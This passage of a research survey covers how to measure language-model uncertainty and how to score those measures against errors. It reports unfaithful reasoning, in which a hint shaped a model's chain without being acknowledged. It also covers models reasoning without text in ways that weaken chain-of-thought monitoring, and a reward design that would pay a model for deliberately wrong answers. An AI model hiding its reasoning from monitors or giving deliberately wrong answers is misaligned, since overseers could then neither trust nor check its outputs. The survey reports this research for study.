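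The model gave the professor's answer more often as more sentences of the reasoning were kept, even though it could no longer see the professor's hint. The hint had therefore influenced the text itself, through small choices about which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. The share of runs ending in the professor's answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible, so a tester scanning such a chain for a jump from 50% to 95% would find none.

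In other cases the answer comes first and the reasoning follows. Boppana and colleagues forced early answers from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b and had another model read the same partial reasoning to see whether the reasoning had reached a conclusion. On general exam questions, which mostly test recall, the models could often give their final answer almost at once, long before the second model could find it in the text. On difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1's forced answers improved at about the same rate as the second model's predictions, which suggests that DeepSeek-R1 needed the reasoning. The difference was smaller for gpt-oss-120b. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a forecasting model, which gave its usual answer on 67% of questions when forced to answer with no reasoning.

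A correct answer does not show that the reasoning behind it is sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers to school mathematics problems with checkable steps often came with invalid reasoning, particularly on harder problems. Invalid reasoning can still influence the answer. Resampling would detect this influence, but it does not measure whether the reasoning is faithful.

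### Sub-questions settled without text

Newer models can reason more without writing it down. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model is better at predicting text. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence of the link between text prediction and reasoning without a chain of thought.

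The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the institute's figures for mathematics in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

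Resampling can mislead a tester when the model settles a question without writing it down. Suppose the model in the *Rusalka* example knows when both composers died but is unsure which one wrote the opera. Its reasoning goes straight from "I need to know when the composer died" to "He died in 1904", so it settles on a composer while producing the year and never writes his name. The share of "yes" answers jumps at the second sentence, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model was unsure of the date. The answer-supply test can expose the mistake. If naming Dvořák in the prompt makes the year come out the same every time, the doubt was about the name.

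The model might instead settle on Dvořák before it writes anything. The share of "yes" answers then starts near 95% and stays there, which shows only that nothing in the text changed the outcome. But the same model might name Dargomyzhsky in half of its replies when asked directly who composed *Rusalka*, so a tester who finds no fork in the reasoning should still sample the sub-questions separately.

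## Asking the model how sure it is

Sampling every sub-question twenty times is slow and takes a lot of compute. Asking the model how sure it is adds only a line or two to the prompt, and a tester can ask in several ways.

| Request | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A number with the answer | "Who composed *Rusalka*? Give the probability that your answer is right." | A percentage for one answer |
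| A judgement of a proposed answer | "Proposed answer: Antonín Dvořák. Is this true or false?" | The probability of "true" |
| A forecast before answering | "How likely are you to know who composed *Rusalka*?" | A probability for the question, not for any particular answer |
| A verbal grade | "Say how certain you are, using a word such as 'likely'." | A phrase |
| The option to decline | "Answer only if you know." | An answer or a refusal |

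The number is the easiest to collect, but small models often put it near the maximum whether or not the answer is right.

### Judging a proposed answer

The judgement and the forecast both come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters. The researchers sampled an answer from a model, put it in a new prompt as a "proposed answer" and asked the model whether it was (A) true or (B) false. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to (A).

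Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved the calibration much more than the ranking. Answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Models judged their own answers less well than they judged answers from smaller models, possibly because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

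The model was better at judging short answers when the prompt also listed five of its own samples as "brainstormed ideas". But the list shows the model how often it gave each answer, so the score partly repeats the result of sampling and is no longer a separate check on it.

Later results for P(True) are mixed. Semantic entropy predicted errors better than P(True) in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, but the multiple-choice version of P(True) by Cao and colleagues beat semantic entropy on trivia. That version includes the option "None of the above", which lowered accuracy and calibration in the 2022 study because the models rarely chose it.

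Training a model to be a helpful assistant can distort these probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found one such model badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. On a true-or-false question, that temperature changes a probability of 0.95 to 0.76. The adjustment moves every score towards 0.5 but keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. When a provider withholds token probabilities, a tester can ask for the verdict many times and count how often it is "true", though this loses most of the saving over repeated sampling.

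### Forecasting whether the model will know

P(IK), for "I know", is a model's forecast of whether it will answer a question correctly. To produce it, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained that output on trivia questions, sampling 30 answers to each. If 20 of the 30 were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". This trained the output to predict the share of sampled answers that would be right. They also tried training the model to state a percentage in words, but early experiments showed no major gains.

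The table shows the AUROC of the largest model's forecasts. Neither version had trained on the school mathematics problems.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Code | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics | 0.624 | 0.752 |

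The model's ranking of questions carried over to new tasks better than its probabilities did. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic questions well, but its Brier score on them was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks. Its probabilities for new tasks were mostly too low, but on school mathematics they were too high after the broader training.

A forecast of success can also be high because the question is easy to guess, even if the model doesn't know the answer. The researchers credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A composite integer is a product of smaller whole numbers, and 74 of the 100 numbers qualify, so a model that picks at random will seem to know the answer about three-quarters of the time. Yes-or-no sub-questions have the same problem, since a guess is right half the time. Questions with many possible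 answers but only one correct answer are better tests.

### One confidence for each sub-question

To find the uncertain step, a tester asks each sub-question in a new conversation and requests a confidence level for the answer. If a sub-question depends on an earlier answer, the prompt should state that answer: "Suppose Dvořák composed *Rusalka*. In what year did he die, and how likely is your answer to be right?" Otherwise the stated confidence reflects uncertainty about both the composer and the year.

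A single confidence for the whole answer can't separate these doubts. Suppose a conclusion needs three steps, each with a 0.9 chance of being right, and the chances are independent. The chance that all three are right is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

A model that is certain of two steps and gives the third a probability of 0.73 would report the same overall figure. Only the third step would then need checking, while in the first case all three do.

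The simple product also fails when the steps depend on one another. The general rule is

P(all right) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | steps 1 and 2)

where each factor after the first is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are. If the model learned all three facts from one source, it may get them all right or all wrong, and the chain is then right 90% of the time. If no two errors ever occur together, it is right only 70% of the time. With ten steps at 0.9, the product is 0.35, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

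Even the correct product gives the chance that every step is right, which can be lower than the chance that the conclusion is right. Suppose a model is asked whether the composer of *Rusalka* died before the First World War. It gives Dvořák a probability of 0.6 as the composer and, if he was the composer, gives 1904 a probability of 0.95 as the year of his death, so the chance that both are right is 0.57. But Dargomyzhsky, the other candidate, also died before the war, so the model should be almost certain that the composer was dead by then. To get the model's confidence in the conclusion, the tester needs the weighted mixture from the answer-supply test.

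### Training that rewards calibrated confidence

Developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as knowledge, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracted a penalty based on the Brier score:

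reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². For an answer that is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average and stating 1 earns 0.40. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

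Some other penalties would encourage deliberate mistakes. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that has an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average, even when the model honestly states a confidence of 0.5. The model would do better to give an obviously wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0, which earns 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with supporting paragraphs. In two-thirds of the questions, they left out one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. The table compares results on HotpotQA with averages over six question sets not used in training.

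| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

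After ordinary training, the model's HotpotQA scores are the same as if it always stated 100% confidence. The calibration reward removed nearly all of that calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On new tasks the error is still large, at 0.21, so a tester shouldn't take a stated 80% literally there. The reward also made the model less likely to state high confidence in contradictory answers when it answered the same question several times.

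Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a model to state how much its own answers vary. They sampled several answers to each question and calculated their entropy, using the measure based on graded similarity from Walha and colleagues' earlier work. Entropy is not a probability, so they fitted an S-shaped curve that converts it into the chance of a wrong answer, using questions with known answers. The model then read a question and an answer it had already written, reasoned about its uncertainty and stated a number u. The reward depended on how close u was to the target t from the curve:

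reward = 1 − max(0.05, |u − t|)

Any number within five percentage points of the target earns the maximum of 0.95. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of factual questions and also tested it on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with a Brier reward based on whether each answer was right.

| Method | Calibration error, factual | AUROC, factual | Calibration error, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
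|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Before training, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The calibration error of 0.032 on mathematics is impressive for a new task, but the AUROC of 0.667 means the model still had trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that always stated its average accuracy as its confidence would also have a low calibration error. The model's confidence ranked answers about equally well under both rewards, so the gain from using entropy was in how closely the stated confidence matched the actual accuracy.

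Training on entropy also carries over the main weakness of repeated sampling, because the reward teaches the model to state low uncertainty about errors it makes consistently. The curve reduces this problem a little by reflecting how often low-entropy answers are wrong on average.

One confidence for one answer still doesn't show what the alternatives are. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list several candidate answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the correct candidates and subtracts the average Brier penalty. In one example, given a patient's symptoms, the model assigned 0.40 to tuberculosis and 0.30 each to pneumonia and bronchitis, which is an entropy of 1.57 bits. A tester could use such a list in the answer-supply test instead of sampled candidates and weights, since it takes less compute to produce.

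On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, lists of three candidates contained an average of 0.27 correct answers, compared with 0.22 for three separate replies from a model trained to give one answer. The lists also used about a third as many tokens. But on medical diagnosis, the first candidate was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The confidence given to each candidate can also be imprecise. In the tuberculosis example, the model ranked bronchitis below pneumonia in its reasoning but gave both a confidence of 0.30.

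### Words for likelihood

People often prefer words to percentages, but a model may not use those words as people do. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* compares the two uses for 115 phrases from psychology studies in which people had assigned numbers to them, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The researchers prompted models to answer questions using such phrases, then fitted a value to each phrase so that the values best predicted which answers were right. The table shows some results for GPT-4o on science questions.

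| Phrase | Value fitted to GPT-4o | Value from people |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Sure | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| I think | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Almost certain | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Very likely | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| Likely | 0.00 | 0.66 |

For GPT-4o, "almost certain" was a slightly worse sign that an answer was right than "I think", although a reader would take it as much stronger. The fitted values are better read as a ranking than as probabilities, because values for rare phrases rest on few examples, and it is hard to believe that every answer GPT-4o called "likely" was wrong. The fit also shows only how often answers with a given phrase were right, not what the model "means" by the phrase.

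On school mathematics, scoring GPT-4o's phrases with the values people assign to them gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than guessing. Fitted values raised it to about 0.6. Values fitted to one model worked fairly well on others, with AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.72 on the science questions. A tester who wants to use such phrases to measure confidence should first check them against a few hundred answers from the same model on similar questions.

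### Declining to answer

A model that can decline gives the coarsest report of all, and current models differ enormously in how often they use the option. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model failed to answer correctly:

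rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + refusals)

The table gives recent rates. The rates for OpenAI's models come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the others come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

| Model | Reasoning effort | Month in 2026 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | November | 59% |
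| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | November | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | October | 4% |

The rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not as a share of all its answers. On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all questions. Since 21% of all questions were not answered correctly, its rate is roughly 57% (12 out of 21).

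A low rate doesn't require self-knowledge. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first answers all 60 correctly and declines 30 of the other 40, so its rate is 10/40, or 25%. The second declines three-quarters of all questions at random. It gets 15 right and 10 wrong and declines 75, so its rate is 10/85, or 12%. The second model has the better rate even though its refusals don't depend on what it knows. Only its accuracy of 15% reveals the problem. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis' results page listed the tiny MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

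A high rate can likewise come from a habit of answering. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 percentage points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, but Artificial Analysis recorded almost the same accuracy for both, at 55% and 56%. The newer model gave far fewer wrong answers without giving noticeably more right ones. It can't have been declining at random, or its accuracy would have fallen much further. The older model may have been just as able to detect when it was likely to be wrong, but answered anyway. The rate can also change with reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

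Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on the scoring. If a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points, answering pays when

p > k / (k + 1)

When there is no penalty for mistakes, a model should always guess, however well it knows its limits. A tester can therefore state a penalty in the prompt and vary it to estimate the model's confidence. If a model names the composer of *Rusalka* when the penalty is one point but declines to answer when it is three, it is acting as though its confidence were between 0.50 and 0.75. This assumes that the model responds sensibly to penalties, which the tester can check on questions with known answers.

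The rate also counts every wrong answer as a guess, including false facts that the model would repeat every time. If a model's rate is near 60%, its answering a sub-question is weak evidence that it knew the answer. A refusal is more informative if the model usually gets such questions wrong when the tester insists on an answer.

### Self-knowledge or an estimate of difficulty

Training could teach a model to state useful confidences without any access to its own state. For example, if the model usually gets questions about obscure composers wrong, it can learn to state a low number whenever a composer seems obscure. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that P(IK) may partly measure how hard a question is in general. To check, they compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different text. Forecasts were somewhat better for the model's own answers than for the other model's.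 The forecasts therefore captured something specific to the model, but the small difference suggests that general difficulty explains much of the rest.

P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a document containing the answer. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because such a document makes the question easier for anyone.

Results from the separate classifier in Damani and colleagues' experiment support the same conclusion. The classifier read the question and the finished reasoning but had no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the reasoning. On HotpotQA it ranked answers almost as well as the trained confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69. On new tasks the gap widened to 0.58 against 0.68. The researchers suggest three explanations: a model judging its own answer can draw on the same internal representations that produced it, the model benefits from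 reasoning about its uncertainty in words, and its confidence has to keep adapting as its answers improve during training.

An estimate of difficulty can still predict errors well across a large set of questions, but it is less useful for finding what a particular model doesn't know. It would flag the year of Dargomyzhsky's death as doubtful even for a model that had learned it, and it would miss a well-known fact that the model gets wrong.

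## Comparing measured uncertainty with actual errors

Researchers can't look up how uncertain a model is about the year Dargomyzhsky died, but they can check whether its answer is correct. They therefore usually score an uncertainty test by how well it predicts mistakes. They ask a model many questions with known answers, compute an uncertainty score for each reply, mark the reply right or wrong, and calculate the AUROC.

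Comparing measured uncertainty with actual errors gives only indirect evidence about uncertainty. A model can be wrong without being in doubt, or be unsure and guess correctly, and both cases count against a test that measured its doubt accurately. The AUROC also depends on how researchers grade the answers, how long the answers are and which questions they pool.

### The marking rule and answer length

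A common marking rule counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference is "Antonín Dvořák" and the model replies "The opera Rusalka was composed by Antonín Dvořák". The reply's F1 score is 0.4. Many studies require at least 0.5, so they would mark this correct reply as wrong. A threshold of 0.3 would count it as correct.

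Length distorts some uncertainty scores in the same direction as it distorts the marking. If every word has a probability of 0.95, a two-word answer has a probability of 0.90 and an eight-word answer has 0.66, even if the model is equally sure of the name. The long answer is wrongly marked as incorrect, and its low probability wrongly suggests that the model is unsure. Because these two mistakes coincide, the AUROC rises.

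*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compares seven marking rules across eight uncertainty measures, four models and four sets of questions. It shows that marking errors unrelated to the uncertainty score add noise and can pull the AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favour any method, whereas errors that share a cause with the score do favour some methods. Reply length alone was competitive with real uncertainty measures when replies were marked by word overlap, but it ranked last when another language model marked them. Language-model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 replies, though a judge can introduce a shared bias if the same model supplies the uncertainty score. For short sub-questions, a tester can avoid most of these problems by asking for only a name or a four-digit year.

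Answers can also vary because a question has several right answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), as the number of right answers went from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, while a confidence score based on entropy fell from 71.6 to 65.6. Entropy will predict errors less well when a test mixes questions that have several right answers with questions that have only one, even if it measures the spread of answers perfectly.

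### Question difficulty

An uncertainty score can predict errors just by separating hard questions from easy ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine of the answers to the easy question are right, and all ten have a certainty score of 1. One of the answers to the hard question is right, and all ten have a score of 0. The AUROC for all twenty answers together is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, because right and wrong answers have the same score.

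Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the two contributions:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same question. In the example, that is 18 pairs out of 100, and the formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. If researchers collect only one answer per question, λ is zero, and the AUROC can't show whether a score separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

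Differences in difficulty between problems can make a test seem much better at judging a model's reasoning than it is. Published probes use the early part of a model's reasoning to predict whether the final answer will be right, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95. Bulut found that a measure of each problem's difficulty, without using the reasoning, had an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A reconstruction of one of the probes, using only the first four tokens, had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among solutions to the same problem.

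A score that reflects what this particular model finds hard is useful for ranking sub-questions, but for choosing between two sampled answers to one sub-question, the relevant figure is the within-question one, which tends to be lower. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures based on token probabilities with five reasoning models, on competition mathematics and science. Every measure was better at comparing questions than at comparing answers to the same question, and for gpt-oss-20b, comparisons between answers to the same question were close to guessing.

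### Ranking well but badly calibrated

A test can rank answers fairly well by their chance of being right and still misstate that chance. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took all the answers to which two models gave an average token probability of at least 0.95. Only 74.6% of these answers were right for Mistral-7B and 73.8% for Qwen3-8B. The probabilities still helped somewhat to identify the wrong answers, since discarding the least confident fifth raised accuracy to 77.7% and 79.3%, respectively.

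Someone with enough answers marked right or wrong can correct the confidence scores, for example by reading 0.95 as roughly 74%. This leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so it doesn't help find the quarter that are wrong. The correction may also fail on a different kind of question.

### Stable errors

Stable errors are the most serious problem for repeated sampling. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) counts an error as stable only if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same thing.

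Nine Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, answered science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many stable errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Stable errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models get larger.

The table shows how well several methods separated right answers from each kind of error. The ranges cover four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions.

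| Method | AUROC, varying errors | AUROC, stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the other set of questions | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy fails on stable errors almost by definition. If every sample agrees, the entropy is zero, and a right answer can't score lower. Token probabilities and probes don't have to fail in this way, so their results are more informative. Both also did worse on stable errors, but the probes still did much better than guessing.

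An overall AUROC hides this difference because it averages over both kinds of error. Suppose a test scores 0.90 on varying errors and 0.45 on stable ones. If one error in five is stable, its overall AUROC is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.81. If half the errors are stable, it falls to 0.675. A test can therefore score lower on a better model if more of that model's errors are stable, even though it measures spread just as well.

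### What post-training does to confident errors

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. This post-training appears to make models commit many more errors with high confidence. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues used 22,267 factual questions to compare five models before and after post-training. They defined a confident error as a wrong answer with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The original models made between 38 and 104 such errors each, and the post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many. Giving both versions the same plain prompt reduced the difference, but the post-trained models still made at least four times as many.

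They also followed one Llama model through the stages of its training. The last column gives the share of confident answers that were wrong, calculated from their results.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 63 | 6.5% | 4.1% |
| Training on example replies | 258 | 13.3% | 8.0% |
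| Training on preferred replies | 621 | 21.3% | 11.6% |
| Training on checkable answers | 852 | 24.6% | 13.5% |

Confident errors became nearly fourteen times as common, but confident right answers also became much more common. The chance that a confident answer was wrong roughly tripled, and that chance is a better guide to how much a user should trust a confident answer.

A possible cause is preference training, which widens the gap between the probabilities of a preferred and a rejected reply. The pressure to widen the gap weakens as the gap grows but never stops, so training can keep making an answer more probable without adding any knowledge. When the researchers limited the gap, confident errors fell by only 2.4% after one pass through the training data, but by 35% after eight passes in a deliberately extreme run.

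To test whether confident errors were stable, Huang and colleagues drew ten more samples for each one at a temperature of 0.7. They report persistence rates of 68.4% for Mistral-7B and 72.3% for Qwen3-8B. They describe this figure as both a share of errors and a share of samples, so it doesn't necessarily mean that all ten samples agreed that often. Persistence fell as temperature rose, from above 94% for both models at 0.2 to 44% and 50% at 1.0.

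They then tested whether self-consistency, the share of samples that agree, could separate 500 confident errors from 500 confident right answers. Its AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral and 0.516 for Qwen, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. This implies that the right answers varied about as much as the wrong ones. Two measures that need token probabilities did better. Final-layer entropy, the spread of the model's next-token probabilities, scored 0.686 and 0.732, and the answer's average token probability scored nearly as high, at 0.661 and 0.723.

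These results come from models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and selecting confident answers makes the task unusually hard. The results don't show how often current frontier models make stable errors.

### Finding errors that sampling misses

A second model can help because different models tend to make different stable errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same stable error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined that probe's score with the original probe's score.

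Using a second model to check answers improves error detection but changes what the test measures. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave all the weight to the larger model. With that weighting, the test is a form of fact-checking and doesn't measure the smaller model's uncertainty.

A detector published in May 2026 uses only the original model. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, start from the idea that many parts of a model's training support a well-learned fact, while a stable error depends on a narrow memorised pattern. A small disturbance should upset the error more. They compute the gradient g, the change to the parameters of the network's last block that would make the answer more probable. Then they add a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question, compute a new gradient g′, and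 combine the two:

score = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

The score is high when the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction. On questions where a model's five samples largely agreed, the score's AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The gain was at least 0.14 on one set of questions but as little as 0.01 on another.

Liew and colleagues marked the answers in this test with BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. Santilli and colleagues found that most such measures reflect human judgement poorly, so the exact figures are less certain than they look. The detector also needs open weights and works only when the answer contains a name or similar entity. It may wrongly flag rare facts that are true, such as the year of Dargomyzhsky's death, because a model may have memorised those narrowly too.

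### Consistency and correctness

Two models can give the same wrong answer but differ in how consistently they repeat it. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a medical question about a pregnant woman that Llama 3 8B and its instruction-trained version both got wrong. When the answer options were shuffled, the original model changed its choice, while the instruction-trained version kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

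Their February 2026 study tested whether four common error detectors respond to correctness or to this kind of consistency. It used three sets of multiple-choice questions and 16 older models with up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt would produce it at least 80% of the time. Across the models, average detector scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 combinations of detector and question set, but between right and wrong answers in only six.

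Ganesh and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that these methods detect consistency, not correctness. Six of the comparisons did show a difference in correctness, and the test measured how reliable each difference was, not how large. The evidence for their conclusion is clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where most errors were consistent and none of the four detectors reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers add that this isn't entirely surprising, because the detectors are meant to measure uncertainty and have no outside source of facts.

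### Errors that rewording corrects

A model may give the same wrong answer every time to one wording of a question but answer another wording correctly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues use this to classify errors. They ask each question in many equivalent ways, with different instructions and sampling settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation when the model never expresses doubt, and put it in a separate category when the model expresses doubt at least once. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for almost the opposite, a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily between samples. About ten paraphrases were enough to give fairly stable labels.

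The study tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on factual questions, with and without an instruction allowing them to reply "I don't know". The table also shows how often seven uncertainty-based detectors missed each kind of error.

| | Persistent errors | Errors that rewording corrects | Expressed doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, answer-only instructions | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share, "I don't know" allowed | 4% | 64% | 32% |
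| Missed, answer-only instructions | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Missed, "I don't know" allowed | 50% | 36% | 31% |

Most of the persistent errors moved into the last category once the model was allowed to express doubt. A model that keeps asserting wrong answers may therefore have doubts that the prompt discouraged it from expressing. But one "I don't know" among many versions is enough to move an error, so the table doesn't show that the models usually admitted ignorance. The remaining errors were harder to detect, although the detectors varied widely.

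An error also counts as correctable if the model answers correctly under just one rewording of the question. On the typical question with a correctable error, Gemma was right under only 17% of rewordings and Llama under 13%. Some of those right answers may be lucky guesses rather than facts the model has learned.

Persistence across wordings is also different from stability across samples. If a model always gives 1866 as the year of Dargomyzhsky's death under one wording and always gives 1869, the correct year, under another, its error is stable across samples but rewording corrects it. A model that alternates between 1866 and 1871 under every wording makes an error that persists across wordings, though its answers vary across samples. Entropy over repeated samples of one prompt detects only the second model's problem.

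Kim and colleagues found that words of doubt were best at identifying expressed doubt, and methods based on agreement between samples were best at fixing errors that rewording corrects. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read hidden states were best at detecting persistent errors.

### The charge that the tests only cluster outputs

In the May 2026 debate over these methods, *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uncertainty tests for language models are just unsupervised clustering, or sorting items into groups without knowing the correct groups. Semantic entropy does this explicitly, by grouping answers that mean the same thing. Measures based on graded similarity do it implicitly, by estimating how many groups the answers form. Both measure how closely the answers agree, so they can't distinguish consistently wrong answers from consistently right ones.

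The argument is weaker for P(True) because the evidence is a plot in which answers with high and low P(True) occupy different regions of the model's hidden states. That separation would be unsurprising for any number the network computes from those states, so the plot doesn't show that P(True) works by clustering.

Chen and colleagues also show that the methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. Using Qwen2.5-32B, they compared the 10% of questions that each of three methods rated most uncertain. Judging by their figures, any two of these lists shared between 15% and 37% of their questions, whereas two random lists would share about 10%. They also object that the scores depend on the temperature and other settings.

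Chen and colleagues raise a good objection to the central charge themselves. Uncertainty describes a model's beliefs, so an accurate measure should report little uncertainty when training has given the model a firm but false belief about the composer or the date. They accept that measuring belief is useful for research. They answer that someone relying on a model needs to separate right answers from wrong ones, and that researchers already treat the tests as measures of truth when they score them by AUROC against correctness.

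The reply is largely convincing when the goal is to find which sub-questions a model is uncertain about. Grouping answers helps estimate the model's answer distribution, which is a real property of the model under a given prompt and temperature. The disagreement between methods is still a problem. If two tests of the same model's uncertainty pick almost unrelated questions, either at least one is a poor measure or they measure different things. The reply also doesn't prove that every model that consistently makes the same error is certain of its answer, since rewording the question or allowing "I don't know" may reveal some uncertainty.

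### Which uses survive

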